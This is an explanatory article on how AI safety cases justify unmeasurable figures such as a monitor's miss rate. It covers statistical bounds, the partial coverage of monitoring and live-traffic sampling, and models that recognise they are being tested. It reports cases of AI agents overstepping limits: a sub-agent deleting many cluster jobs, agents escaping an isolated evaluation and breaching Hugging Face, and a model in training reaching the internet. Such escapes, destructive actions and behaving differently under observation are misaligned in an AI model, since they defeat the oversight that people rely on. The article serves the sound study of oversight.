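# How safety cases justify numbers that cannot be checked against data, such as a monitor's miss rate

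## What a safety case is, and why some of its numbers cannot be checked

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, usually so that a regulator or a board can decide whether the system may run. Since about 2024, researchers and companies have proposed and begun to write them for advanced AI systems. Many of these arguments depend on a probability, such as the chance that a monitor (a person or program that reviews an AI system's actions and flags harmful ones) will miss a harmful action. Often no available data can confirm that probability, so the people who write and review the case have to justify it some other way.

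### Origins and parts

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to the Windscale fire of 1957, after which the British nuclear industry adopted them in 1965. Offshore oil and gas adopted them after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham derailment of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Alongside this change, regulators moved from prescribing designs to setting goals, and left operators to show how they had met them. They reasoned that operators know their own systems best and that fixed rules lag behind fast-moving industries.

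There is little evidence that safety cases work. Habli and colleagues favour them but concede that industries adopt them because they look sensible, not because anyone has shown conclusively that they help. The review into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan in 2006 drew attention to how a safety case can become mere paperwork.

Engineers commonly break a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test result, that establishes facts a reader can trust, and an argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds that a case must state its scope, the conditions under which it holds,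 and that reviewers should presume the system unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise.

Buhl and colleagues also sketch a case for a general-purpose model open to anyone with a free account. The objective is to keep the probability of an event with 1,000 or more deaths below 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) a year. The argument is that the model lacks the capability to cause such an event, and the evidence includes capability tests, reports from outside testers and consultations with experts. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would suffice. In this example, the difficulty is that the objective is a probability, and capability tests do not produce a figure such as one in ten million.

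Earlier the same year, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) applied the method to advanced AI in *Safety Cases*. In their version, the developer estimates the probability that its systems will cause a catastrophe during the deployment period and shows that the estimate is below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1%. Writers of a safety case may assign a probability to each claim and combine these into an overall figure. For a one-year deployment, 0.1% is ten thousand times the limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, though both figures are only examples.

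AI developers have since taken up parts of the practice. For a set of argument sketches, Anthropic adopted the UK AI Safety Institute's definition of a safety case, and it wrote that a case should ideally end in a bound on the probability of catastrophe. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report has much of the form of a safety case, with numbered claims, a list of mitigations and an overall assessment of risk. OpenAI's *Research and releases* lists initial guidelines for safety cases that cover the training of its models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still describes the debate about safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) as nascent.

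### A monitor's two error rates

When a system is clearly capable of serious harm, its developer can no longer argue that it is safe because it lacks the ability, and has to argue that safeguards, such as a monitor, make it safe. The monitor's miss rate, also called the false negative rate, is the share of harmful actions it fails to flag. Its false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it flags. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), each step of a model's output gets a score, and the monitor raises an alarm when a score falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold produces more alarms, so the monitor misses less but raises more false alarms. A monitor that flagged everything would have a miss rate of zero but would be useless, because its alarms would not distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones.

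Suppose testers mix 200 planted cases (harmful actions made on purpose to test whether the monitor flags them) with 10,000 harmless actions, and get these fictitious counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 198 | 2 | 200 |
| Harmless actions | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The miss rate is 2/200, or 1%, and the false alarm rate is 300/10,000, or 3%. Because harmless actions far outnumber harmful ones, 300 of the 498 flags, or about 60%, are false alarms.

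In live use, nobody has the figures in the rows of this table. The company sees only 498 flagged actions and 9,702 unflagged ones. Its staff can read the 498 and sort the harmful from the harmless, but to find the two misses they would also have to read the other 9,702 and judge them more accurately than the monitor did. Without the number of misses, they can't know the total number of harmful actions, so they have neither the numerator nor the denominator of the miss rate. Planted cases avoid this problem because the testers know how many they made.

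A monitor can miss a harmful action because it never reads it. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a later Anthropic report, one of the company's monitors reviews 25% of consequential tool calls from common coding agents and 0.2% of other traffic that involves tools, counting only internal traffic. A monitor that reads a quarter of all actions and misses 1% of the harmful ones it reads will overlook about 75% of single harmful actions (1 − 0.25 × 0.99), although a long series of harmful actions gives it more chances to catch one. A safety case that quotes a 1% miss rate therefore has to make clear whether the rate applies to the actions reviewed or to all actions.

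The same commentary describes how an employee, whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor automatically monitored, gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. One of the sub-agents it started deleted a large number of jobs, and people discovered the incident only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. If the action had done no visible damage, nobody would have counted it.

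### Measurement, extrapolation and judgement

A percentage in a safety case may be a measured rate, an estimate extrapolated from a measurement, or a number based on judgement alone, and all three look alike on the page.

A measured rate comes from counting outcomes under the conditions the claim is about. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions of AI coding agents and found two kinds of severe misconduct, each in about 2% of sessions (about 170). For a claim about those agents and users, 2% is a measured rate, though some sessions may have been mislabelled.

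Applying a measured rate to conditions in which nobody has measured it is extrapolation. The 1% in the table above was measured on planted cases, so applying it to a real attempt by a real agent is an extrapolation, though the two uses are easy to confuse. In a correction dated three days after its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, had covered one key component of the monitoring system and not the full system. Applying a result for that component to the full system requires a further argument about how the remaining parts behave.

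When a number rests on judgement alone, someone with relevant knowledge picked it by weighing reasons, without counts to base it on. Ratings in words can work the same way. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of misalignment (an AI system acting on aims that its developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, while acknowledging that its own arguments probably still supported "very low". The caution may well have been sensible, but it did not follow from the formal argument.

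Extrapolations and judgements both start out as unvalidated estimates, meaning that nobody has compared them with outcomes from the conditions they are meant to describe. Some can be validated later. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with earlier OpenAI models, had a new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour in the replies. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the rates from live use. Forecasts in the study generally fell within a factor of two to five of the rates observed later, but one was 21 times too low. They predicted that the model would use a web browser as a calculator, while appearing to have run a search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2. Unlike this behaviour, the failures that matter most to a safety case are too rare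 to count and too harmful to let happen, so forecasts of them cannot be checked this way.

### Why the data run out

The most obvious obstacle is that some failures are too rare to show up in tests. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it is about 10%, yet a model that held a billion conversations would produce it about a hundred times. Clymer and colleagues use the term "black swans" for inputs that trigger such failures and are too rare to appear in evaluation but still turn up in use. Tests that find no failures put an upper limit on the failure rate, but that limit shrinks only in proportion to the number of tests, and a target such as 10⁻⁷ a year means one expected event in ten million years of operation.

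Running more tests does not help if the test cases differ from real ones. Williams and colleagues point out that developers write many evaluation prompts by hand, generate others artificially, and pick still others because they are likely to make a model fail. Such prompts are useful for finding failures but give poor estimates of how often failures will happen in real use. To estimate that rate, the developer needs a representative test, one whose cases resemble those of real use closely enough. Tests can also differ from real use in the amount of effort involved. Clymer and colleagues give the example of evaluators who spend less effort looking for jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) than users will collectively spend after release.

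Small mismatches between test conditions and real use can cause large errors. Williams and colleagues started from real conversations and used the same procedure to count misbehaviour before and after release, but they still attribute the 21-fold error mainly to differences between their simulated environment and the live one. They calculate that with a perfectly faithful environment, their largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. They could work this out because they had the live data. Someone who tests a monitor by planting harmful actions usually has no collection of real serious attempts to compare them with, so they can only argue that the planted actions resemble real ones.

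The third obstacle is that the system may behave differently under test or change afterwards. To find out how recognisable tests are, Williams and colleagues gave complete transcripts to separate copies of the model GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. The copies classed 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests as evaluations, against 5.38% of those from live traffic. They often relied on cues as crude as an exam-style question. This shows that a model can recognise tests, but not that it behaves differently as a result. Other results in the study come closer to showing that it does. In the tests aimed at misaligned behaviour, the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, against 0.018% in live use. The graders also judged that this awareness had affected the model's decisions more often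 in these tests than in simulated conversations. The copies classed only 5.12% of the simulated conversations as evaluations, so the problem looks largely soluble for ordinary chat. It is harder to solve for rare, high-stakes situations, because developers have to stage them.

On change over time, Lee and colleagues contrast AI with the engineered systems for which safety cases were developed. Those systems give the same output for the same input, and the assurance holds until the design changes. The developers of an AI model discover its capabilities after training, and a company that builds on another firm's model may receive an unrequested update. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues handles this with an expiry condition. It allows for one year of expected improvement in the prompts and tools around the model, plus some further training, and requires a new safety case once those allowances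 run out. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more during a single model's deployment than between that model and its successor, though changes to the model's standing instructions make the comparison less clear.

### A coding agent over one year

Take a company that runs an AI coding agent, a program that writes and executes code with little supervision, for one year. Its safety case puts the chance of a serious harmful attempt in that year at 5%, the monitor's miss rate at 1%, and the chance of grave harm after a miss at 10%. These figures are invented. If grave harm requires an attempt, a miss and then bad luck, and if the company may treat the year as holding at most one attempt, the risk is

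0.05 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000.

Each factor has to be conditional on the one before it. The 1% must be the monitor's miss rate for serious attempts, not for planted cases in general, and the 10% must apply to the attempts the monitor misses, which may not be typical.

The company could measure how often its agent commits lesser offences, as *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* did, but serious attempts are too rare for one company to measure. At 5% a year, it would expect one in twenty years, long after it had replaced the agent. A thousand companies that ran the same agent in similar ways and pooled their records would expect fifty in one year, which is enough to estimate a rough rate. But they would count only the attempts that someone noticed, so they would still need a figure for the miss rate.

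The miss rate is the easiest of the three numbers to test. The company can plant several hundred cases and count how many the monitor misses. The result carries over to real use if the planted cases resemble a serious attempt by this agent, if the monitor reads the same share of actions in both settings, and if neither the agent nor the monitor has changed or behaves differently during the test. Records will show what share the monitor reads and which versions were running, but not whether the planted cases resemble a serious attempt or how the agent behaves when it has no sign of a test.

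Measuring the 10% would require many missed attempts with known results, and no responsible company would let attempts run just to collect that data. Drills can answer parts of the question, such as how often backups restore a deleted database or how soon staff notice that a service has stopped, but the rest is a matter of judgement.

The product is harder to check against data than any of its factors. At a risk of 1 in 20,000 a year, a thousand such companies would together see one case of grave harm every twenty years on average. An error in any factor also changes the product proportionally. If the 1% miss rate were too low by the same factor as Williams and colleagues' worst GPT-5.4 forecast, the actual miss rate would be 21% and the risk about 1 in 950 a year.

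## What testing can establish, and where it stops

In the coding-agent example, the company put its monitor's miss rate at 1%. If it tests the monitor on about 300 planted harmful actions and the monitor catches them all, the company can claim an upper bound of 1%, but only for harmful actions of that kind.

### The bound from a clean test

Suppose the monitor misses each planted case with probability p, and the cases are independent, meaning that a miss on one makes a miss on another no more likely. The chance that the monitor catches all n cases is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, such a clean run would take a lot of luck. By convention, statisticians rule out every value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value left is the 95% upper bound:

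(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996.

| Planted cases, all caught | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) |

A single miss in 300 raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. The fictitious counts given earlier, two misses in 200, give a measured rate of 1% but an upper bound of 3.1%. Using 3.1% instead of 1% raises the yearly risk in the coding-agent example from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 6,400.

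A monitor with a true miss rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of catching all 300 cases in a test. A developer who reran the test on fresh cases until the monitor caught them all would have about a 50% chance of succeeding within 14 runs, without improving the monitor. The bound therefore holds only if the developer fixes the number of cases in advance and reports every run.

The calculation also doesn't give a 95% probability that the miss rate is below 1%. To get such a probability, the company needs a prior, a distribution that describes what it believed about the miss rate before the test. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the test result. A uniform prior treats every miss rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, while the Jeffreys prior puts more weight near 0 and 100%. Williams and colleagues used the Jeffreys prior to estimate a rate of (K + ½)/(N + 1) from K occurrences in N samples,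 so a count of zero never gives a rate of zero. The table adds an optimistic prior, roughly what a company would believe if it had already seen the monitor catch 10,000 cases.

| Prior | 95% upper bound before the test | Average after 300 clean cases | 95% upper bound after 300 clean cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 95% | 0.33% | 0.99% |
| Jeffreys | 99.4% | 0.17% | 0.64% |
| Optimistic | 0.030% | 0.010% | 0.029% |

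The uniform prior gives almost the same answer as the bound derived without a prior. The test adds little under the optimistic prior, because the company was already almost this confident before testing.

The prior matters most when the claimed miss rate is far below what the test can resolve. A monitor that misses one case in a thousand has a 74% chance of catching all 300 cases in a test, and one that misses one in a million has a 99.97% chance. Someone who considered the two rates equally likely before the test would give the lower rate a probability of only 57% after a test with no misses. A claim of one in a million after such a test therefore rests on prior belief. Some statisticians use the least favourable prior that fits the few beliefs an assessor is willing to defend.

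### Very low failure rates

Software engineers ran into this limit decades before anyone wrote a safety case for AI. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), written at NASA, considers systems whose probability of failure must not exceed 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ in a mission of one to ten hours. If failures arrive at a constant rate, T hours without one give a 95% upper bound of about 3/T failures per hour. Showing that a system meets the most lenient of these requirements, 10⁻⁷ in one hour, would therefore take 3 × 10⁷ failure-free hours, or about 3,400 years of testing a single copy. The strictest, 10⁻⁹ in ten hours, would take about 3.4 million years. Testing ten thousand copies in parallel would reduce these times to about four months and 340 years.

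Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as engineers fix faults. They concluded that neither these models nor fault-tolerant software, in which several separately written versions back each other up, could remove the need for excessive testing.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observed that a quantitative approach to risk requires a rigorous demonstration that the software meets its target, and that this demonstration is usually missing for the most critical software. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they wrote that requirements of less than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, or per cycle, for some safety-critical systems had prompted the earlier paper. Establishing the 95% bound at 10⁻⁹ failures per hour takes three billion failure-free hours,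 or about 340,000 years.

A Bayesian calculation is no more favorable. With a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely, a system that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of running another year without failing, and a 1 in 11 chance of running another ten. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood wrote that the levels of reliability one can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

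*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. On American roads, about 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven. Showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving fleet does no worse would take about 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would take the same cars about 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years. Car makers can at least count crashes and injuries, which are far more common than deaths, but then they have to argue that the death rate rises and falls with the rates of crashes and injuries.

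Planted cases are much easier to accumulate than miles of test driving. A program can write them by the million and a monitor can read them in parallel, so a developer could in principle establish an upper bound of one in a million on the miss rate within weeks. Whether that bound holds in real use depends on where the cases came from.

### Which cases the bound covers

Suppose the monitor misses 1% of the planted cases and 1% of the real attempts that resemble them, which make up 95% of all real attempts. It misses half of the other 5%, which are of a kind the testers never thought of. The overall miss rate is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 50%, or about 3.5%. The testers would still measure 1% if they planted a million more cases of the familiar kinds.

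Unforeseen kinds of failure do occur. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff who used a model built for long tasks observed failures that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from these failures. Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures inevitably appear only under the full range of real use, and looks for them in how users respond to the model.

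The assumption that test cases are independent is also less plausible when they are mass-produced. If 300 planted cases are 30 rewordings of each of ten ideas, and the monitor always treats rewordings of the same idea alike, the test has only ten independent results. The upper bound on the miss rate is then 26% instead of 1%.

Testers can bring planted cases closer to real ones by starting from recorded incidents, using the same agent and tools as in live use, and giving the job to people who did not build the monitor and who have as much time as a determined attacker. They also need to keep the test cases separate from those used to tune the monitor. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, reports that OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. Monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than monitors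 based on two sibling models, but OpenAI acknowledged that this was partly because it had optimised the monitoring prompt for Sol.

Testers can also try the monitor on kinds of case that its developers have not seen. They sort their cases into, say, 20 kinds, then tune the monitor on 19 and test it on the one left out, repeating this for each kind. If the monitor catches all 20, the 95% upper bound on the chance of missing the next new kind is 14%. That is much weaker than a bound of 1%, but it is closer to the question a safety case has to answer. It still assumes that the next kind will be no stranger than the 20 the testers thought of.

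Testers can also check realism by experiment. Williams and colleagues showed a model pairs of agent transcripts, one real and one with simulated responses from the agent's tools, and asked which was real. With their best simulator, the model chose the simulated transcript 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. With their basic simulator, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. A company could compare planted cases with real ones in the same way, at least for minor misconduct, since it may have real examples of that.

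### Checks on live traffic

A check on live traffic avoids the problem of unimagined cases, because the traffic contains whatever the agents actually do. OpenAI described such a check in October 2026. The first layer of its monitoring system is a set of activation probes, small classifiers that check a model's internal activity for worrying patterns. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, even though this causes false alarms. Diario TI reports that the company is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misconduct, so it sends a second model both the traffic they flag and a random 5% of the rest. The second model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI's most advanced training runs and the internal traffic of its coding agent Codex skip the probes and go straight to this reviewer, so the 5% sample covers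 only the remaining traffic.

Let M be the number of harmful actions that the probes clear in some period, and assume for the moment that the later layers recognise every harmful action they read. If the sample picks actions independently, the chance that it contains at least one of these M actions is 1 − 0.95^M.

| Harmful actions cleared by the probes (M) | Chance that the 5% sample contains at least one |
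|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

If the later layers find no harmful actions in the sample, OpenAI can say with 95% confidence that the probes cleared at most 58 of them. That limit is the same whether the probes cleared ten thousand actions in total or ten billion. The sample will probably catch misconduct that recurs hundreds of times, but a single grave action in a year has a 95% chance of being left out of the sample.

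To calculate a miss rate, OpenAI would also need to know how many harmful actions the probes flagged. Suppose the later layers confirm 40 flagged actions as harmful and find no harmful actions in the sample. Up to 58 more could have gone undetected, so the probes' miss rate could be anything from 0 to 59%. If the later layers had confirmed 2,000, the upper limit would be about 3%. Like planted tests, the sample therefore gives a tight estimate for common misconduct but a very loose one for rare misconduct.

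It is unclear from the press accounts whether OpenAI samples single actions or whole conversations, which matters for long tasks. If an agent spreads its misconduct over 100 actions, OpenAI has a 99.4% chance of reading at least one of them if it samples each action separately, but only a 5% chance if it samples whole conversations.

The assumption that the later layers recognise everything is the weakest part of the calculation. Suppose the probes clear 200 harmful actions in a given period, and the sample contains ten of them. If the reviewer recognises nine of the ten, OpenAI would estimate 180 misses, which is close. But actions that get past the probes may also be harder for the reviewer to recognise. If the reviewer recognises only three, the estimate falls to 60. If both layers fail on this kind of action, the reviewer finds none, and OpenAI would conclude with 95% confidence that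 there were at most 58 misses when there were 200. A larger sample would make this error worse, since OpenAI would estimate zero misses if the reviewer read everything and recognised nothing.

To measure shared misses, OpenAI would have to judge some of the sample by other means. People could read part of it, or investigators could compare it with network logs, which record what an agent did regardless of how its transcript reads. OpenAI's system does compare sensitive work with such logs, but the published descriptions suggest that this happens only after the earlier layers have flagged a case. The company could also plant cases that it knows the probes miss and count how many the reviewer catches. The result would apply to the planted cases, which may not represent the real cases that the probes miss.

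Traffic that never reaches the monitoring system cannot appear in a sample. Diario TI reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, tested an earlier version of OpenAI's system and found that about 10% of the Codex traffic it was meant to cover may have gone unreviewed between May and July 2026. OpenAI says it has since corrected most of the weaknesses they found.

### The replay of the Hugging Face incident

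OpenAI has also offered a replay as evidence for its expanded system. In July 2026, agents in one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running on that evaluation, but it later ran its current monitors on the recorded behaviour. In the replay, they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. According to the Tribune, OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to step in.

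The replay tested the monitor on one incident, which it caught. The formula for a clean test then gives an upper bound of 95% on the miss rate, so the result rules out only a monitor that misses nearly everything. Even that conclusion is generous, because the formula assumes that the tester chose the case without regard to how the monitor would do on it. OpenAI expanded its monitoring because of this incident and uses recorded incidents to evaluate its monitors, so the incident may have shaped the system being tested. The incident was also conspicuous, since agents coordinated on an improvised message board and ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. A single agent that quietly did one harmful thing would be a harder test.

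The replay is better evidence for a narrower claim, that the current monitors would flag this sequence of events if it happened again. Engineers routinely rerun old failures for that purpose after a repair. The replay doesn't show how quickly people would have acted. According to Diario TI, only alerts from the most advanced training runs can wake someone at any hour, and alerts from most other work wait until office hours. If alerts from evaluations also wait, the 30 hours could pass before anyone read one sent on a Friday evening.

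A case from September 2026 is stronger evidence, because the monitors were running at the time. A model in training found a way to reach the internet from an environment meant to be isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. But the case is known because the monitors caught it, and a similar one they missed might not be known. OpenAI has published no detection rates that would show how typical either success is.

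### Forecasting rare failures from common ones

When failures are too rare to appear in a test, a developer can measure how close the system comes to failing and extrapolate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this for harmful replies by language models. A model that refuses a request once may still comply with it one time in a thousand. They call the probability that a request produces the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability. This probability varies between requests, and most of the risk comes from the few requests where it is highest.

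The method starts from a few hundred requests, even if none of them produced a harmful reply. It converts each request's elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which stretches the scale for small probabilities. It then takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line between the score and the logarithm of how rare a score at least that high is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the line passes through a score of −1.5 for the worst request in 100 and −1.2 for the worst in 1,000. Each factor of ten adds 0.3, so the forecast for the worst request in 100,000 is −0.6. These three scores correspond to probabilities of 1.1%, 3.6% and 16%. A developer who had tested 1,000 requests could therefore expect a deployment of 100,000 to include one that produces a harmful reply about one time in six.

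Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining 28% must have been very far off. In a safety case, a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. These forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, in which they sampled complete replies and checked them for useful instructions, the average error was a factor of about 1.5.

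*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) sets out two assumptions behind these forecasts. The first is that the straight line continues beyond the tested range. It does for some distributions of scores but bends for others, including the bell curve. The second is that the tested requests include the kinds that will cause the worst failures in use. If a dangerous kind of request is so rare that the test contains none, the line describes only the other kinds, and the forecast is too low. Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment requests from the same source and did not study what happens when the two differ.

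The forecasts can fail even on requests from a single source. Schwarzer and Niekum took real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one of the worse examples, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050, a set only eight times as large, and the forecast was about 60 times too low. An offensive first word is a crude stand-in for serious harm, but the result is a reason not to trust an unchecked extrapolation over several factors of ten. Schwarzer and Niekum also propose training models to have a more predictable tail, which reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings.

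*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) calculates the risk of a whole deployment from the risk of single requests. If a share s of requests exceeds some danger level, the chance that at least one of n independent requests exceeds it is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. For example, if one request in 10,000 exceeds it, a deployment of 10,000 requests has a 63% chance of including at least one. The formula is exact, but for rare dangers s has to be extrapolated.

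Williams and colleagues instead counted failures in simulated conversations, without extrapolating to rarer ones. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error of the forecasts was a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, 12 of the 20 forecasts were too low, seven were too high and one matched. Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. But they were more accurate than that assumption in eight of the eleven categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

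OpenAI puts the limit of the method at about one failure in 200,000 messages. For kinds of failure that nobody had yet named, Williams and colleagues could rule out only those more common than about one in 35,000. They assumed that an audit of about 700,000 real replies would detect any new kind of misconduct that appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten such kinds. The zero-failure formula would give about one in 230,000 for the same sample, but it assumes that a single example is enough for the audit to detect a new kind. Even the limit of one in 35,000 depends on the audit never missing a kind that appears ten times, which the researchers could check on only one real example.

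Williams and colleagues suggest measuring rarer failures by testing in situations where misconduct is more likely, then correcting the count for the bias. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that provoking many severe failures may be dangerous, even in a test. A set of planted cases is already a biased sample of this kind, because harmful actions are far more common in it than in real use. To correct for the bias, a company has to know how common each kind of harmful attempt is in real use, but it has no records that show this for serious attempts.

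## Replacing an unknown value with a pessimistic one

A company that cannot measure a probability may not need to know it. It can calculate the risk using a pessimistic value, one that overstates the danger, which engineers call a conservative assumption. If the calculated risk is still acceptable, the true value would not change the decision.

To use a pessimistic value in the coding-agent example, the company first identifies the number it cannot confirm, which is the monitor's miss rate for serious attempts. It then works out whether a higher or lower value raises the risk. A higher miss rate does, because the company multiplies it by the 5% chance of an attempt and the 10% chance of grave harm after a miss. The company then chooses a miss rate at or above the highest credible value, recalculates the risk and compares the result with its target. Suppose the target is a risk of at most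 1 in 1,000 a year, which is also an invented figure.

### How pessimistic to be

The simplest choice is to give the monitor no credit and set its miss rate at 100%. Nobody has to defend this value, since no miss rate can be higher. The risk is then 0.05 × 1 × 0.10, or 1 in 200 a year. If the company's target were 1 in 100, it could make its case without testing the monitor. With a target of 1 in 1,000, the company needs evidence that the monitor reduces the risk enough to meet the target.

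A less extreme choice is to test the monitor under conditions harder than real use. Suppose testers write 200 planted cases that they expect to be harder to catch than any real attempt, and the monitor misses 24. The measured miss rate is 12%, with a 95% upper bound of 16.5%. Using the upper bound gives a risk of about 1 in 1,200. This works only if the cases are harder for the monitor, not just subtler to the people who wrote them, because a monitor may catch things that people overlook and miss things that they find obvious.

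The company can also use the upper end of an interval from an ordinary test, which was 3.1% for the earlier test with two misses in 200. This is the least pessimistic choice, because the interval allows only for luck in the sample.

| Choice | Miss rate | Risk per year | Within 1 in 1,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 1% | 1 in 20,000 | Yes |
| Upper end of the interval | 3.1% | 1 in 6,400 | Yes |
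| Harder test, upper end of the interval | 16.5% | 1 in 1,200 | Yes |
| No credit | 100% | 1 in 200 | No |

### The break-even miss rate

Instead of trying one value after another, the company can solve for the highest miss rate at which it still meets the target:

break-even miss rate = target ÷ (chance of an attempt × chance of grave harm after a miss) = 0.001 ÷ (0.05 × 0.10) = 20%.

The company then has to show only that the miss rate is below 20%, which is much easier than showing that it is 1%. Its best estimate of 1% could be too low by a factor of 20 before the conclusion failed. That margin is wide, but slightly smaller than the error in Williams and colleagues' worst GPT-5.4 forecast. The margin also depends on how much the monitor reads. A monitor that misses 1% of the harmful actions it reads has to read at least 81% of all actions to keep the overall miss rate for single actions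 below 20%.

The break-even value is only as reliable as the other two inputs, and neither was measured. The table shows the result when the company replaces them with the most pessimistic values possible.

| Chance of an attempt | Chance of grave harm after a miss | Highest miss rate that meets the target |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 5% | 100% | 2% |
| 100% | 10% | 1% |
| 100% | 100% | 0.1% |

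The company would need a clean test on 14 representative cases to establish the first of these limits, and on about 3,000 to establish the last.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) solves a similar equation for AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each type of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the harm that would occur without AI. Another factor, exposure, is 1 when anyone can use the model and lower when the developer restricts access. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. A limit of $500 million would require a cut to about 0.7%, and both figures are highly uncertain. Anterola and colleagues chose the inputs themselves, as illustrations, and their evidence is weakest on how well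 access restrictions work. The result is therefore a requirement for such restrictions, with little evidence on whether any meet it.

Without such a calculation, a reader cannot tell whether a safeguard's test result is good enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer's framework because the developer does not explain in detail why meeting its safeguard thresholds would keep the remaining risk within its tolerance.

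### A safety case for safeguards against misuse

The UK's AI Security Institute worked with outside researchers on an example of how to choose which measurements of a safeguard to take and what thresholds to set on them, according to the institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer relies on refusal training, identity checks, programs that screen requests and replies, and account bans. It wants to show that, with these safeguards in place, the assistant adds less than a set amount of expected harm.

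The developer hires a red team to get harmful help from the assistant despite the safeguards, and records how much time this takes. It tests account bans separately and adds the time they would cost. The safeguards therefore enter the calculation as a delay, with no explicit miss rate. To turn the delay into a risk, the developer calculates expected yearly harm as

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

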